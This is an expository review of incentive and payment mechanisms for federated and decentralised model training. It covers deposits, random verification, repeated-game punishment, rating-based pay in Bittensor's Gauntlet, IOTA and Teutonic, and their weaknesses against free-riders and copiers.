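If rewards come only at the end of training, participants may leave before then. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024) instead give each participant a model in every round, whose quality depends on the participant's contribution. But federated averaging relies on all participants starting each round from the same model. A participant that starts from a worse model sends back a worse update, and the errors spread from round to round. Wu and colleagues therefore restore a common reference model at random, and they prove that all participants eventually get the optimal model.

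Guaranteeing that everyone eventually gets the best model also weakens the punishment, because a participant that contributes little only gets it later. A few months' delay may matter a great deal to a bank competing for customers and much less to a hospital.

*OPTION* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) charges participants for each download of the model. The scheme is for asynchronous federated learning, in which participants download the model and send updates in their own time and the server does not wait for stragglers. This makes it easy to download the model repeatedly without ever sending an update. Participants pay in credits, which they earn by sending updates that the server has verified. The fee must be at least the estimated cost of producing the improvement in the model since the participant's last download. Otherwise, buying the model would be cheaper than helping to train it. The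 prices must also leave active participants no worse off and keep the server within a fixed budget. The server keeps a running total of how far it has missed each of these targets and adjusts its prices to bring the totals down.

In tests with 80 participants and three image datasets, OPTION produced at least 24% more valid updates than the best rival scheme. The shared model reached 85.3% accuracy on CIFAR10, against 81.1% for the best rival. The advertised minimum accuracy gain of 3.01% is a relative figure. On handwritten digits, participants' own copies averaged 93.4% against 90.7%. The tests measured free-riding indirectly, by how far prices strayed from the estimated cost of the updates. As printed, the formula for a participant's benefit adds the cost of training instead of subtracting it, so the results on whether participants cover their costs may look better than they should.

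Models used as rewards are easy to copy. A participant with the full model can pass it to one without it, and a single leak removes the reason to contribute.

### Paying for data and for accuracy

Money avoids the copying problem, but someone has to supply it and the server has to decide who has earned it. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, pay participants for making their data more representative. They measure how far participant k's data is from a reference mix with

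δ_k = ½ Σ |share of class y in k's data − share of class y in the reference|,

where the sum runs over all classes. With ten equally common classes, a participant whose images all show the same class has a δ of 0.9, and one with equal numbers of each has 0. The server then picks another participant j at random and pays k an amount that rises with

Q / (Φδ_k² + Φδ_j² + Υ).

The server chooses Q, and the constants Φ and Υ depend on the training process. The denominator is an upper limit on how much the two participants' models can differ in performance. A participant can therefore raise its pay by collecting examples of the classes it lacks. The random choice of partner makes it harder for participants to coordinate.

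Pang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if each participant's effort has only a limited effect on the others' pay. If collecting data costs too much, that equilibrium may be one in which nobody takes part. In their simulations, participants did best on average at the calculated level of effort, though their pay fluctuated with the random choice of partner. The fluctuation can be large. With Pang and colleagues' smallest estimated constants (Φ = 300 and Υ = 200), a participant with a δ of 0.1 is paid on Q/206 if its partner is equally good and on Q/446 if its partner has a δ of 0.9. An honest participant's pay therefore depends partly on luck in partners, which also makes the group scores less precise.

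The money can also come from customers. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism in which an organisation can join the training, buy the finished model or do neither, and the buyers' payments go to those who trained. The prices give every organisation the same net benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth £10 to each of 20 hospitals, that training costs £30 per hospital, and that five hospitals are enough to train it. The total net benefit is £200 − £150 = £50, or £2.50 per hospital. The 15 buyers therefore pay £7.50 each, a total of £112.50, and the five that train receive £22.50 each. A hospital that could have trained cheaply may receive a negative reward.

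Li and colleagues prove that the payments balance whenever the total benefit is positive. Since each participant's net benefit rises and falls with the total, nobody gains by switching between training and buying. The prices also allow for another participant making the model worse, which can happen when data differs a lot. On 20 Raspberry Pi computers, the mechanism raised total benefit by up to 352% and lowered the platform's extra payments by up to 93%, compared with the best possible result when only those who train get the model. Much of the gain must come from letting others buy the model, since their benefit counts towards the total.

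The mechanism pays organisations for joining, and Li and colleagues assume that those who join train on all their data. If a hospital in the example joined and returned the model unchanged, it would receive £22.50 and save £30. Li and colleagues leave this choice to future work.

### Getting participants to report their costs honestly

Many payment rules depend on costs that only the participants know. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme intended to make honesty about costs each participant's best choice. It defines a participant's loss as the error of the participant's model plus the cost of its data. A penalty discourages participants from using less data in the group than they would alone. The server sets the penalty so that, at the amount a participant would use alone, using one data point fewer would raise the penalty by exactly what the participant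 would save.

In another example with invented figures, nine identical participants training alone each use 100 data points and have a total loss of 2, half from errors and half from data costs. If they train together, each using the same amount of data, the loss per participant falls to 1.11. With the server's adjustable setting in the middle of its range, each participant also makes an entry payment of 0.44 before training starts and pays a penalty of 0.44, even though it did exactly as asked. These payments bring its loss back to 2, the same as when training alone.

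The server then sorts participants into random groups of three, and in each group the one with the middle reported cost wins a prize, here 1.19. The prizes come from the other participants' entry payments and do not depend on the winner's own payment, so a participant can affect only its chance of winning, which is highest if its report is close to the median. Bornstein and colleagues assume that participants know nothing about each other's costs, so each takes its own cost as the best guess at the median and reports it truthfully.

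Honest reporting depends on that assumption. A small rural clinic probably knows its costs are higher than a big teaching hospital's, and it would improve its chances by reporting a lower figure. The experiments could not have revealed this problem, because they drew rivals' costs from a distribution centred on each participant's own true cost. In the skin-cancer example, ten simulated hospitals had on average about 66% less loss than if they had trained alone. But FACT only gets participants to report their costs honestly. The server still has to see how much data each participant used, and the paper leaves deliberately bad updates to other work.

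### When some participants' data is more useful than others'

One hospital's data may help a second hospital far more than the second's helps the first. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* compares two budget-balanced payment rules for such cases. The first pays or taxes each participant so that its accuracy plus payment equals its Shapley value. The second, the externality mechanism, is an old idea from the economics of public goods. It reimburses each participant for the cost of its data and charges it for the benefit it gets from the pool. Participants propose amounts and prices for everyone's data, and the rule charges each of them a price that its own proposal cannot change. This works only if each participant's data benefits at least three participants.

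Shapley payments lead participants to contribute too much data, because the Shapley value also counts what a participant would add to very small groups, where each data point is worth more. The externality mechanism gives the best total for the group. Both rules leave everyone at least as well off as training alone if participants have similar data and costs. Otherwise, Shapley payments can leave some participants worse off, even when everyone's data helps everyone else. In a simulation with three participants and handwritten digits, some would have dropped out under Shapley payments at the higher of two cost levels.

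The externality mechanism keeps everyone in as long as nobody's data harms the others, but it is not fair in the Shapley sense. In one example with useful but unequal data, one participant received 1.39 times its Shapley value and another only 0.80 times. The mechanism charges participants whose data does more harm than good so much that they would rather train alone, so the server doesn't have to exclude them.

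### Threatening to stop cooperating

Organisations that train together repeatedly can also punish cheats by withdrawing their own effort. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, model this as a game that repeats without end. Each step is a complete training project, perhaps monthly for banks and weekly for hospitals, and in each step participants decide how many of their records to use. A participant's cost is

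ρ(1/√(XG) + 1/G) + E x,

plus fixed charges. Here x is the number of records it uses, X is the total that everyone uses, G is the number of rounds, ρ is how much accuracy matters to it and E is the cost of training on one record.

In a single step, each participant wants the total to reach (ρ²/(4GE²))^(1/3) records and uses its own records only to make up what the others leave short. The participants that care most about accuracy relative to their costs train on all their data, at most one trains on part of its data, and the rest free-ride. Suppose five hospitals have 100 records each and want totals of 180, 200, 250, 300 and 400. The last two use all their records, the third uses 50, and the first two use none because the total of 250 is already more than they want.

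The two free-riders could do better by making a deal. If each trains on 20 records, at a total cost of 20 each, the better model is worth about 22 to the first hospital and 26 to the second. Neither would do this alone, because the first hospital's 20 records are worth only about 12 to it, and the second's only about 14. Zhang and colleagues' general strategy turns as many free-riders as possible into contributors without making anyone worse off than if everyone acted selfishly.

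The first hospital is still tempted to cheat, because it gains 1.8 per step by keeping the deal but would gain 11.5 in one step by doing nothing while the second does its part. Suppose the second hospital then stops cooperating for good, the simplest kind of punishment. Keeping the deal is better for the first hospital only if it values a gain in the next step at 84% or more of the same gain today. Zhang and colleagues prove that a punishment strategy can make their cooperative plan a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains at any stage by being the only one to depart from the plan, even when it calls for punishing someone.

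In simulations, the strategy cut the number of free-riders by up to 99.3% and increased the data used by up to 82.3%. If free-riders are counted in whole numbers, a 99.3% cut requires at least 134 of them at the start, but such projects have at most about a hundred organisations.

### Whether the threat survives noise

The analysis assumes that the server can verify each contribution, for example with secure hardware, and that everyone knows how much data the others use. It also assumes that participants honestly report how much they value accuracy relative to their costs, though a participant that understates this value may be mistaken for a natural free-rider. Under secure aggregation, the members would have to judge from the model's accuracy whether someone has cheated.

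Let v be the benefit per step that a participant gets from cooperation, after training costs, compared with a breakdown. Training costs c, and a benefit in the next step is worth δ times the same benefit now. Cooperation ends for good with probability p_0 after an honest step and p_1 after one with a single shirker. Shirking does not pay if

c ≤ δ (p_1 − p_0) v / (1 − δ(1 − p_0)).

If everyone could see cheating at once and δ were 0.99, v would have to be only about 1% of c. The running example has ten participants, an expected improvement of 1 and training noise with a standard deviation of 1. If each round is a step and cooperation ends whenever accuracy falls, p_0 is 0.159 and p_1 is 0.184, so v has to be at least 6.6 times c. Even if everyone were honest, cooperation would last only about six rounds on average. If only a fall of more than 1 ends cooperation, the average rises to 44 rounds,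 but v still has to be at least 5.5 times c.

Judging 100 rounds together can help, because the effect of steady shirking adds up faster than the noise. Suppose each step is a project of 100 rounds, δ is 0.99 from one project to the next, and cooperation ends only when the total improvement is two standard deviations below what the members expected. Then v has to be only about a quarter of c. If benefits instead lose 1% of their value with every round, the punishment comes so late that v has to be about 13 times c. In both cases the members must know what improvement to expect, so the benchmark problem remains.

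The threat is also doubtful in practice, because after a breakdown all the members would be better off starting again and can agree to do so. Subgame perfection rules out one member backing out of the punishment, but not all of them backing out together. A temporary punishment, such as a month without shared training, is easier to believe but deters less.

### Deposits and random checks

A server that can check an individual's work need not do so every time. In *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification*, Auricchio, Clough and colleagues (2025) have the server check a random selection of participants using proof-of-training, a procedure that verifies that a participant really did the training. Producing, sending and verifying the proofs for everybody in every round would take too many resources. They work out which rewards and checking probabilities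 make honest training worthwhile at the lowest cost to the server.

A deposit makes fewer checks necessary. Let R be the reward for a round, D the deposit, c the cost that a cheat saves and q the chance that cheating is caught, in which case the cheat loses both the reward and the deposit. An honest participant earns R − c. A cheat earns R with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, or (1 − q)R − qD on average. Honesty pays at least as well if

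R − c ≥ (1 − q)R − qD,

which simplifies to

q(R + D) ≥ c.

With c = 1, R = 1.5 and q = 0.1, the amount at stake, R + D, must be at least 10, so the deposit D must be at least 8.5. Without a deposit, the reward would have to be at least 10.

Checks can also fail honest participants. If an honest participant fails with probability f per round, it earns (1 − f)R − fD − c on average, and the condition becomes (q − f)(R + D) ≥ c. If the server checks everyone with a quick test that catches 10% of cheats and wrongly fails 2% of honest participants, the stake must be 12.5 and the deposit 11. An honest participant's average profit then falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per round. If the server instead gives one participant in ten a thorough check that always catches cheats but wrongly fails 2% of the honest participants checked, a deposit of 8.7 is enough, because f is only 0.002 when a tenth of participants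 are checked each round.

The same formula covers penalties based on a round's result. In the running example, treating a fall in accuracy as a failed check gives q − f = 0.025 and a stake of 39.4, the same as the earlier group bonus. Even the individual test that takes little compute needs a stake less than a third as large.

### Participants who cannot afford a deposit

A deposit of 8.5 times the cost of training for one round may be trivial for a bank, but it could keep out a small clinic that would have trained honestly. Bornstein and colleagues make a similar point about schemes in which devices forfeit a registration fee if they fail to do the job. Their 2023 mechanism has no such fee, which they say encourages participation.

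If a participant can deposit only 2, the server can raise the chance of catching it cheating from 10% to 29%, or raise its reward from 1.5 to 8. Both cost money, and the higher reward makes cheating under a borrowed identity more attractive.

A cheaper option is to build up the deposit from the participant's earnings. The server holds back each round's reward until the end of training, and a participant caught cheating loses everything it has earned so far. Since newcomers have little to lose, the server has to check them more often at first.

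| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings already held back | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 or more |
| Chance of a check needed | 67% | 33% | 22% | 17% | 13% | 11% | 10% |

Over the first six rounds, the server needs about one more check per newcomer than it would with a full deposit. The newcomer still pays for its own training during those rounds, but it no longer needs 8.5 up front.

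### Exclusion and new names

A participant that expects to profit from later rounds has something to lose even without a deposit. With a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 1, it makes 0.5 per round. If it values each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, all its future profits are worth 9.5 today. This is more than the deposit of 8.5, so the threat of permanent exclusion would replace the whole deposit.

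Exclusion only works if the participant cannot come back. If it can return under a new name at a cost of 1, it loses only 1 by being excluded, and the server needs a deposit of 7.5 again. A hospital that has signed a contract can't easily rejoin under another identity, but phones often have no lasting identifier in federated learning, and creating another account costs almost nothing. Deposits work better against cheats who return, because they have to pay a new one each time.

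Participants would have an especially strong incentive to leave and rejoin if the server chose or paid them by their running totals under the three group rules. Those totals tend to fall, so even an honest participant would often improve its standing by starting again from zero.

### Why the group rules need a fixed fee

Suppose the server pays and charges participants under the three group rules, at a fixed sum per point. The Good and the Bad only move points between participants and the Ugly only takes them away, so the average participant breaks even or loses money each round, even before the cost of training. If it cares only about money, it would do better not to take part, so the rules are not individually rational.

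The remedy is a fixed fee for taking part, whatever the score. Shirkers also receive it, so it does not change the incentive to train. In the running example, where training costs £1 and nobody takes part in two successive rounds, the fee has to cover the £1 and the average fine.

| Rules in use | Value of a point that makes training worthwhile | Average fine per round | Fixed fee needed |
|---|---|---|---|
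| The Ugly | £39.40 | £6.25 | £7.25 |
| The Good and the Bad | £17.70 | £0 | £1.00 |
| All three | £12.20 | £1.94 | £2.94 |

With all three rules and ten participants per round, the server pays £29.40 in fees and collects an average of £19.40 in fines. The net cost is £10, the same as the cost of the training, compared with £331 for the bonus that pays everyone after a successful round. Someone outside the group still has to provide that £10. Hospitals that want the model enough may not need a fee, since having the model can make up for the loss.

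The fee in the table is enough only for the average participant. An honest hospital with badly labelled data will lose more points and need more money to stay. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* suggests paying each participant upfront the amount by which the mechanism would leave it worse off than training alone. Under the group rules, the server would need to know how good each participant's data is to calculate that amount. A single payment large enough for everyone would overpay the participants who need less.

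A fee also attracts people who don't intend to pay fines. They could open an account, collect £2.94, skip the training and abandon the account once it owed money. Under all three rules a participant can lose two points in one round, or about £24.50, so the server would need a deposit of roughly that size from each account before the first round.

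## Ranking participants against each other in paid, open training runs

Most of the payment schemes described so far exist only in proofs and simulations. The main exceptions run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues its own cryptocurrency, TAO, to people who do AI work. Anyone can register, help train a language model and collect payment without giving a name or signing a contract, so the people running these projects face free-riders who can make real money.

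*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the best documented of these schemes. Each participant trains a copy of the model on public web text and uploads a compressed update to cloud storage, where everyone else can read it. Scorers called validators test the updates and post scores to the blockchain, which pays participants accordingly. In Gauntlet, the validators put up a deposit, which they can lose for dishonest scoring.

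### Testing one update at a time

A language model learns to predict the next token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, and its loss measures how badly it does so. The validator measures the loss of the current model on a random sample of text, applies one participant's update and measures the loss again:

score(n) = L(M_0) − L(M_0 + βU_n),

where L is the loss, M_0 is the model before the round and U_n is participant n's update. The number β sets how far the validator moves the model in the direction of the update. Lidin and colleagues make this step shorter than the one they use in training, because a single update is noisier than an average of many. Longer steps often raised the loss and scrambled the order of the participants. The validator also keeps only the direction in which an update moves each parameter, so participants gain nothing by exaggerating the size of their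 updates.

### Why the scheme uses ranks

The same participant, training in the same way, could get very different raw scores in neighbouring rounds, and the validator had time to test only a few participants in each round. Within a single round, though, the ranking was informative, and participants who had trained on more data scored higher.

Suppose participant A's update lowers the loss by 0.020 in round 10 and 0.006 in round 11, while participant B's lowers it by 0.012 and 0.003. A's update is better in both rounds, but if the validator tests only B in round 10 and only A in round 11, B gets the higher raw score, 0.012 against 0.006.

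Gauntlet treats each round as a match. The validator picks some participants at random, ranks them by score and enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As in chess, finishing ahead of a strong opponent raises a rating more than finishing ahead of a weak one, whereas a plain average of round results ignores the strength of opponents. Ratings carry over to later rounds. Everyone in a match starts from the same model at the same stage of training, so comparing them cancels out the luck they share, which is what makes contests attractive in tournament theory.

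Ranking ignores the size of the gap between participants, so one that always finishes just ahead of its rivals gains as much as one that finishes far ahead. As with the Good and the Bad, everyone could also agree to do half the training without losing any pay, but strangers who can register at any moment would struggle to keep that agreement.

### Catching copies and absentees

Testing each update by itself makes copying profitable. In the earlier example of three hospitals, A and B hold the same data, and each would score the full 0.6 under this method. Someone who copied another participant's published update would score as well as the participant who did the training, and five accounts that uploaded the same update would each get that score.

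To prevent this, Gauntlet gives each participant its own portion of text to train on in every round. The validator tests the update on that portion and on a random sample. It records +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, and it keeps a running average of these marks:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (±1),

where γ sets how slowly old marks fade. A model usually improves most on text it has just seen, so μ settles above zero for participants who trained on their assigned portion. It stays near zero for copiers, whose updates came from someone else's text. A participant's overall score is μ times its rating, so even a copier with an excellent rating ends up near zero.

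The validator needs many rounds to tell a copier from an honest participant. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest update does better on its assigned text 70% of the time, so an honest participant's marks average 0.4. A copier's marks average 0, and a single mark has a standard deviation of 1. The validator then needs 25 marks for each participant to separate the two by two standard deviations. If it tests 5 of 25 participants in each round, that takes about 125 rounds. A copier that also trained briefly on its own assigned text would probably pass both tests. Lidin and colleagues report no experiment with copiers.

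The validator also runs checks that take little compute on a larger set of participants, including all those whose updates currently go into the model. An update fails if it is missing, late or in the wrong format. Participants must also send two parameter values from each block of their copy of the model. Every round moves each parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, so the average gap between these values and the validator's shows roughly how many rounds behind a copy is. A participant fails if its copy is more than three rounds behind by this estimate.

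Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its original value. If μ is negative, however, a failure raises it towards zero and so improves the participant's score. This matters little in practice because participants with a negative μ earn almost nothing.

### Payment by the square of the score

If s_n is participant n's overall score and s_min is the lowest score of all, n's share of the pay is

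(s_n − s_min)² / Σ (s_k − s_min)²,

where the sum runs over all participants. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten GPUs, the chips used for training, would run them as one strong participant and not as ten weak ones.

Suppose that scores are proportional to computing power, the lowest score is zero, and nine participants have ten GPUs and a score of 10 each. A tenth participant of the same size has a squared score of 100 out of a total of 1,000, so it receives 10% of the pay. If it splits into ten accounts with a score of 1 each, their squares add up to 10 out of 910, so it receives 1.1%. Under plain proportional pay, it would receive 10% either way. Squaring favours larger participants because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab.

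Whether one large participant earns more than several small ones depends on how quickly scores rise with computing power. Ten times the GPUs must raise a score by a factor of more than √10, about 3.2, or splitting them among ten participants pays better. Gauntlet's scores come from a rating that depends on who finishes ahead of whom, and the rating need not grow in proportion to computing power. Lidin and colleagues do not test whether one large participant does earn more.

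Squaring scores also puts small participants at a disadvantage. Someone with half the leaders' score earns a quarter of their pay but may have half their costs, so taking part may not be individually rational. This may suit an operator who wants a few powerful participants.

Subtracting the lowest score creates a loophole. With scores of 20, 15 and 10, the three participants receive 80%, 20% and nothing. If the weakest participant registers a second account and leaves it idle at a score of zero, the shares become 55%, 31% and 14%. New accounts start at zero, so an open network will usually already have an account with that score, and adding another would gain nothing. Still, pay under this formula can depend on accounts that contribute nothing.

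### The first run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators tested 5 participants, and the system averaged the updates of the 15 participants with the highest scores, with equal weight. Participants outside the top 15 could still earn a share of the pay, so the scheme also funded a reserve that could replace top participants who dropped out.

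Participants received a training script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but they could change it and use more data. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model conventionally with 15 machines at exactly that rate. They also cite an earlier model trained with DeMo, the compression method that Gauntlet's participants used. The scores are percentages on three multiple-choice tests covering everyday situations (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy).

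| Model | Tokens of training text | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet, paid strangers | 100–200 billion | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Conventional training | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo, published results | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The paid participants' model matched the conventional run's after the same number of rounds. It learned faster in the first half, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that the pay persuaded people to process more data or tune their training. But the amount of data the participants used is uncertain. At the top of the estimated range, they used two thirds more text than the conventional run to reach the same result.

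A separate simulation tested the rating with three participants. One trained on the standard 400,000 tokens per round and another on 800,000. The third paused for three rounds early on, then continued from its outdated model. The raw scores varied from round to round, but the rating soon put the participant with double data clearly ahead and the outdated one behind. This supports the use of ranks, but the test was easy because the differences were large, all three did real training and none tried to deceive the validator.

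### Covenant-72B

The same group then used Gauntlet to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which rules out hobbyists. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections.

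On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included, out of a maximum of 20. The operators deliberately kept slightly more participants active than they needed. The validator probably rejected some updates for poor quality or failed checks, not just for lack of room, because the average number included stayed below 20 even though more than 20 participants were usually available.

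At least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the number of participants because accounts can change hands. But one operator can also hold several accounts, which squared payments are meant to discourage, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, and K2, another centrally trained model of similar size, scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below Llama 2 70B at 84.3% and K2 at 82.9%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems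 "a bit old fashioned in 2026". He considers the way it was trained its unusual feature.

### How much of the success is due to the pay rule

These runs show that paid strangers can train a useful large model together. They are much weaker evidence that Gauntlet's rule made them train honestly. Nobody repeated either run with a flat fee or with no pay, so it is unclear how many participants would have trained anyway. The conventional run used machines the researchers controlled, so it compares the strangers' work with normal training, not with the same strangers' work under another rule.

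The quality of the final model is also a crude test for free-riding, because honest participants largely make up for a few who send harmless but useless updates. Counting excluded updates doesn't give the number of cheats either, because participants may also be excluded due to slow connections, weak hardware or the limit of 20. Cheats who pass every check are recorded as honest participants. The operators could have estimated how many get through by registering their own free-riders without telling the validators and counting how many the system caught.

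Gauntlet also avoids the two hardest problems in federated learning, which are privacy and differences between participants' data. Validators read every update, and the other participants can too, which secure aggregation would prevent. The training text is public, so a validator can assign portions of it and test updates on the same portions. Hospitals could not use this check, because the validator would need a copy of their patients' records. Gauntlet's participants also all draw on the same pool of web text, so a random sample of it tests them fairly, whereas hospitals with different patients have no shared pool.

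The idea that transfers best is to compare participants only with others in the same round and build up a rating over time. A server that sees only group results could rate groups in the same way if it had several groups in each round. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo already make such comparisons in *Detect & Score*, but with points instead of a rating.

### From winner-takes-all to pay for work

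Another Bittensor project started with a more extreme contest but later abandoned it. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes a competition in which each participant trained a complete model alone, then published it. Validators compared the models in pairs on random batches of text. Since anyone could download the leading model and alter it slightly, a newer model won a comparison only if its loss was at least 0.5% lower.

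Each model's pay depended on the share of comparisons it won, and a lead of three percentage points multiplied pay by 20. The best model received about 96% of the money. Participants gained nothing by running several accounts, because only one model could win. The payments came from newly created TAO, so the cost fell on holders of the currency, who acted as Holmström's outside funder. Participants had earned about $5 million by August 2024. Their best model with about 7 billion parameters beat the similar-sized Falcon-7B on one of three text collections.

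The contest also encouraged whoever had the best published model to hold back improved ones until a rival took the lead, because releasing them sooner earned nothing more. Macrocosmos called this a design flaw and planned to let the 0.5% threshold shrink over time. Its *Why IOTA is different* adds that choosing a single winner threw away everyone else's training, even when it contained something useful.

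The replacement, IOTA, started in June 2025. It splits one model among the participants, each of whom handles a few layers and passes the results on (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*). Participants therefore need far less memory than in Gauntlet, where each must hold the whole model.

Validators check participants at random and without warning by repeating part of their work and comparing the results. Pay is proportional to the amount of work that passes. It doesn't depend on how others perform, so participants don't have to outdo each other and gain nothing by withholding work. Splitting work across ten accounts also earns the same as doing it all from one.

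Honest participants' pay still varies somewhat by chance, because it depends on when validators watch them. Each score counts for a fixed period. A longer period makes pay steadier, but lets a participant that has stopped working collect pay for longer. In simulations, Quinque and colleagues found that the network would have to synchronise several times an hour to keep this period below ten hours.

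IOTA's participants must also follow the prescribed method exactly, or their results will not match. Gauntlet rewards anything that lowers the loss, including better training methods that nobody had planned for. Quinque and colleagues accept that IOTA leaves participants no room to improve the algorithm for now.

They also propose a group score called CLASP, which they left out of the first release. Each piece of training text takes a random path through the network, passing through one participant for each group of layers, and CLASP scores each participant by the average loss over all its paths. This is like averaging the results of the rounds a participant joined, but with thousands of small "rounds" instead of a few large ones. In a toy simulation with 25 participants, the saboteurs stood out clearly. But each saboteur raised the loss by 10%, more than twice the normal variation between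 batches, and a free-rider might raise it much less.

### The dispute of April 2026 and what followed

Covenant AI, the company behind Gauntlet, left Bittensor weeks after publishing its 72-billion-parameter model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while presenting it as decentralised, and of suspending payments to Covenant's projects (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026). Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, denied being able to suspend payments. He said that the projects were not running and that selling some of their tokens reduced their payments, as any other sale would (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

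Whoever is right, the dispute shows a risk that Gauntlet's formula does not account for. The formula divides a pot of cryptocurrency whose value depends on market prices and the network's own rules. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Participants pay for GPUs and electricity in ordinary money, so training that was barely profitable could start losing money the same day.

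Steeves replaced Gauntlet with another winner-takes-all contest, Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* explains that the participant with the best model collects all the payments until someone beats that model. TAO Daily, a trade site that strongly favours Bittensor, quotes Steeves as saying that the old system forced everyone to use the same hardware and left them little to optimise. That complaint fits the 72-billion-parameter run better than the original design, which let participants change their hardware and training.

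dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports the results of the contest's first full run, which lasted 70 days, from June to August 2026. Challengers started from the current best model, trained it further in any way they liked and submitted the result. The evaluator compared the two models on the same text. To win, a challenger had to lower the average loss by more than 0.0015, at a significance level of 0.001. Nalebuff and Stiglitz recommended this kind of minimum winning margin, and the contest added a statistical test. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded. If no challenger had been better than the leader, luck would have produced only about two wins.

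The other 1,960 challenges earned nothing, and their training did not go into the model. If every attempt cost the same, a win would have to pay more than ten times that cost for participants to break even on average. Hoarding is probably less of a problem than in the 2024 contest, because a leader lasted only about eight hours on average and a model held in reserve could soon be out of date.

The resulting model has 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is about eight times as large. This does not settle which pay rule is better, because its participants chose their own training data, started later and used a newer model design. The best model was the 191st winner, although about a dozen later challengers each beat the leader at the time. The organisers changed the mix of test data during the run, so winning the next contest did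 not always mean having the best model overall.

IOTA has continued under Macrocosmos. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that a run trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs in five US data centres, at about 65% of the speed of centralised training. With so few machines, this probably tested the communication methods more than the incentives. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos Makes the Case for Liquid Training Over Bigger GPU Clusters* reports that Macrocosmos planned to start work with pilot customers in the second half of 2026.

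### Consortia of organisations

No published account describes a consortium of hospitals, banks or drug companies that pays its members by measured contribution. MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies train models together, seems the most likely exception. Pejo and colleagues call fair scoring essential to its success, but they do not report that the project tied any reward to a score. The interviews by Kuo, Yadav and Smith also suggest that consortia do not pay this way, since the partners in their study relied on contracts, which Bittensor participants never have to sign.
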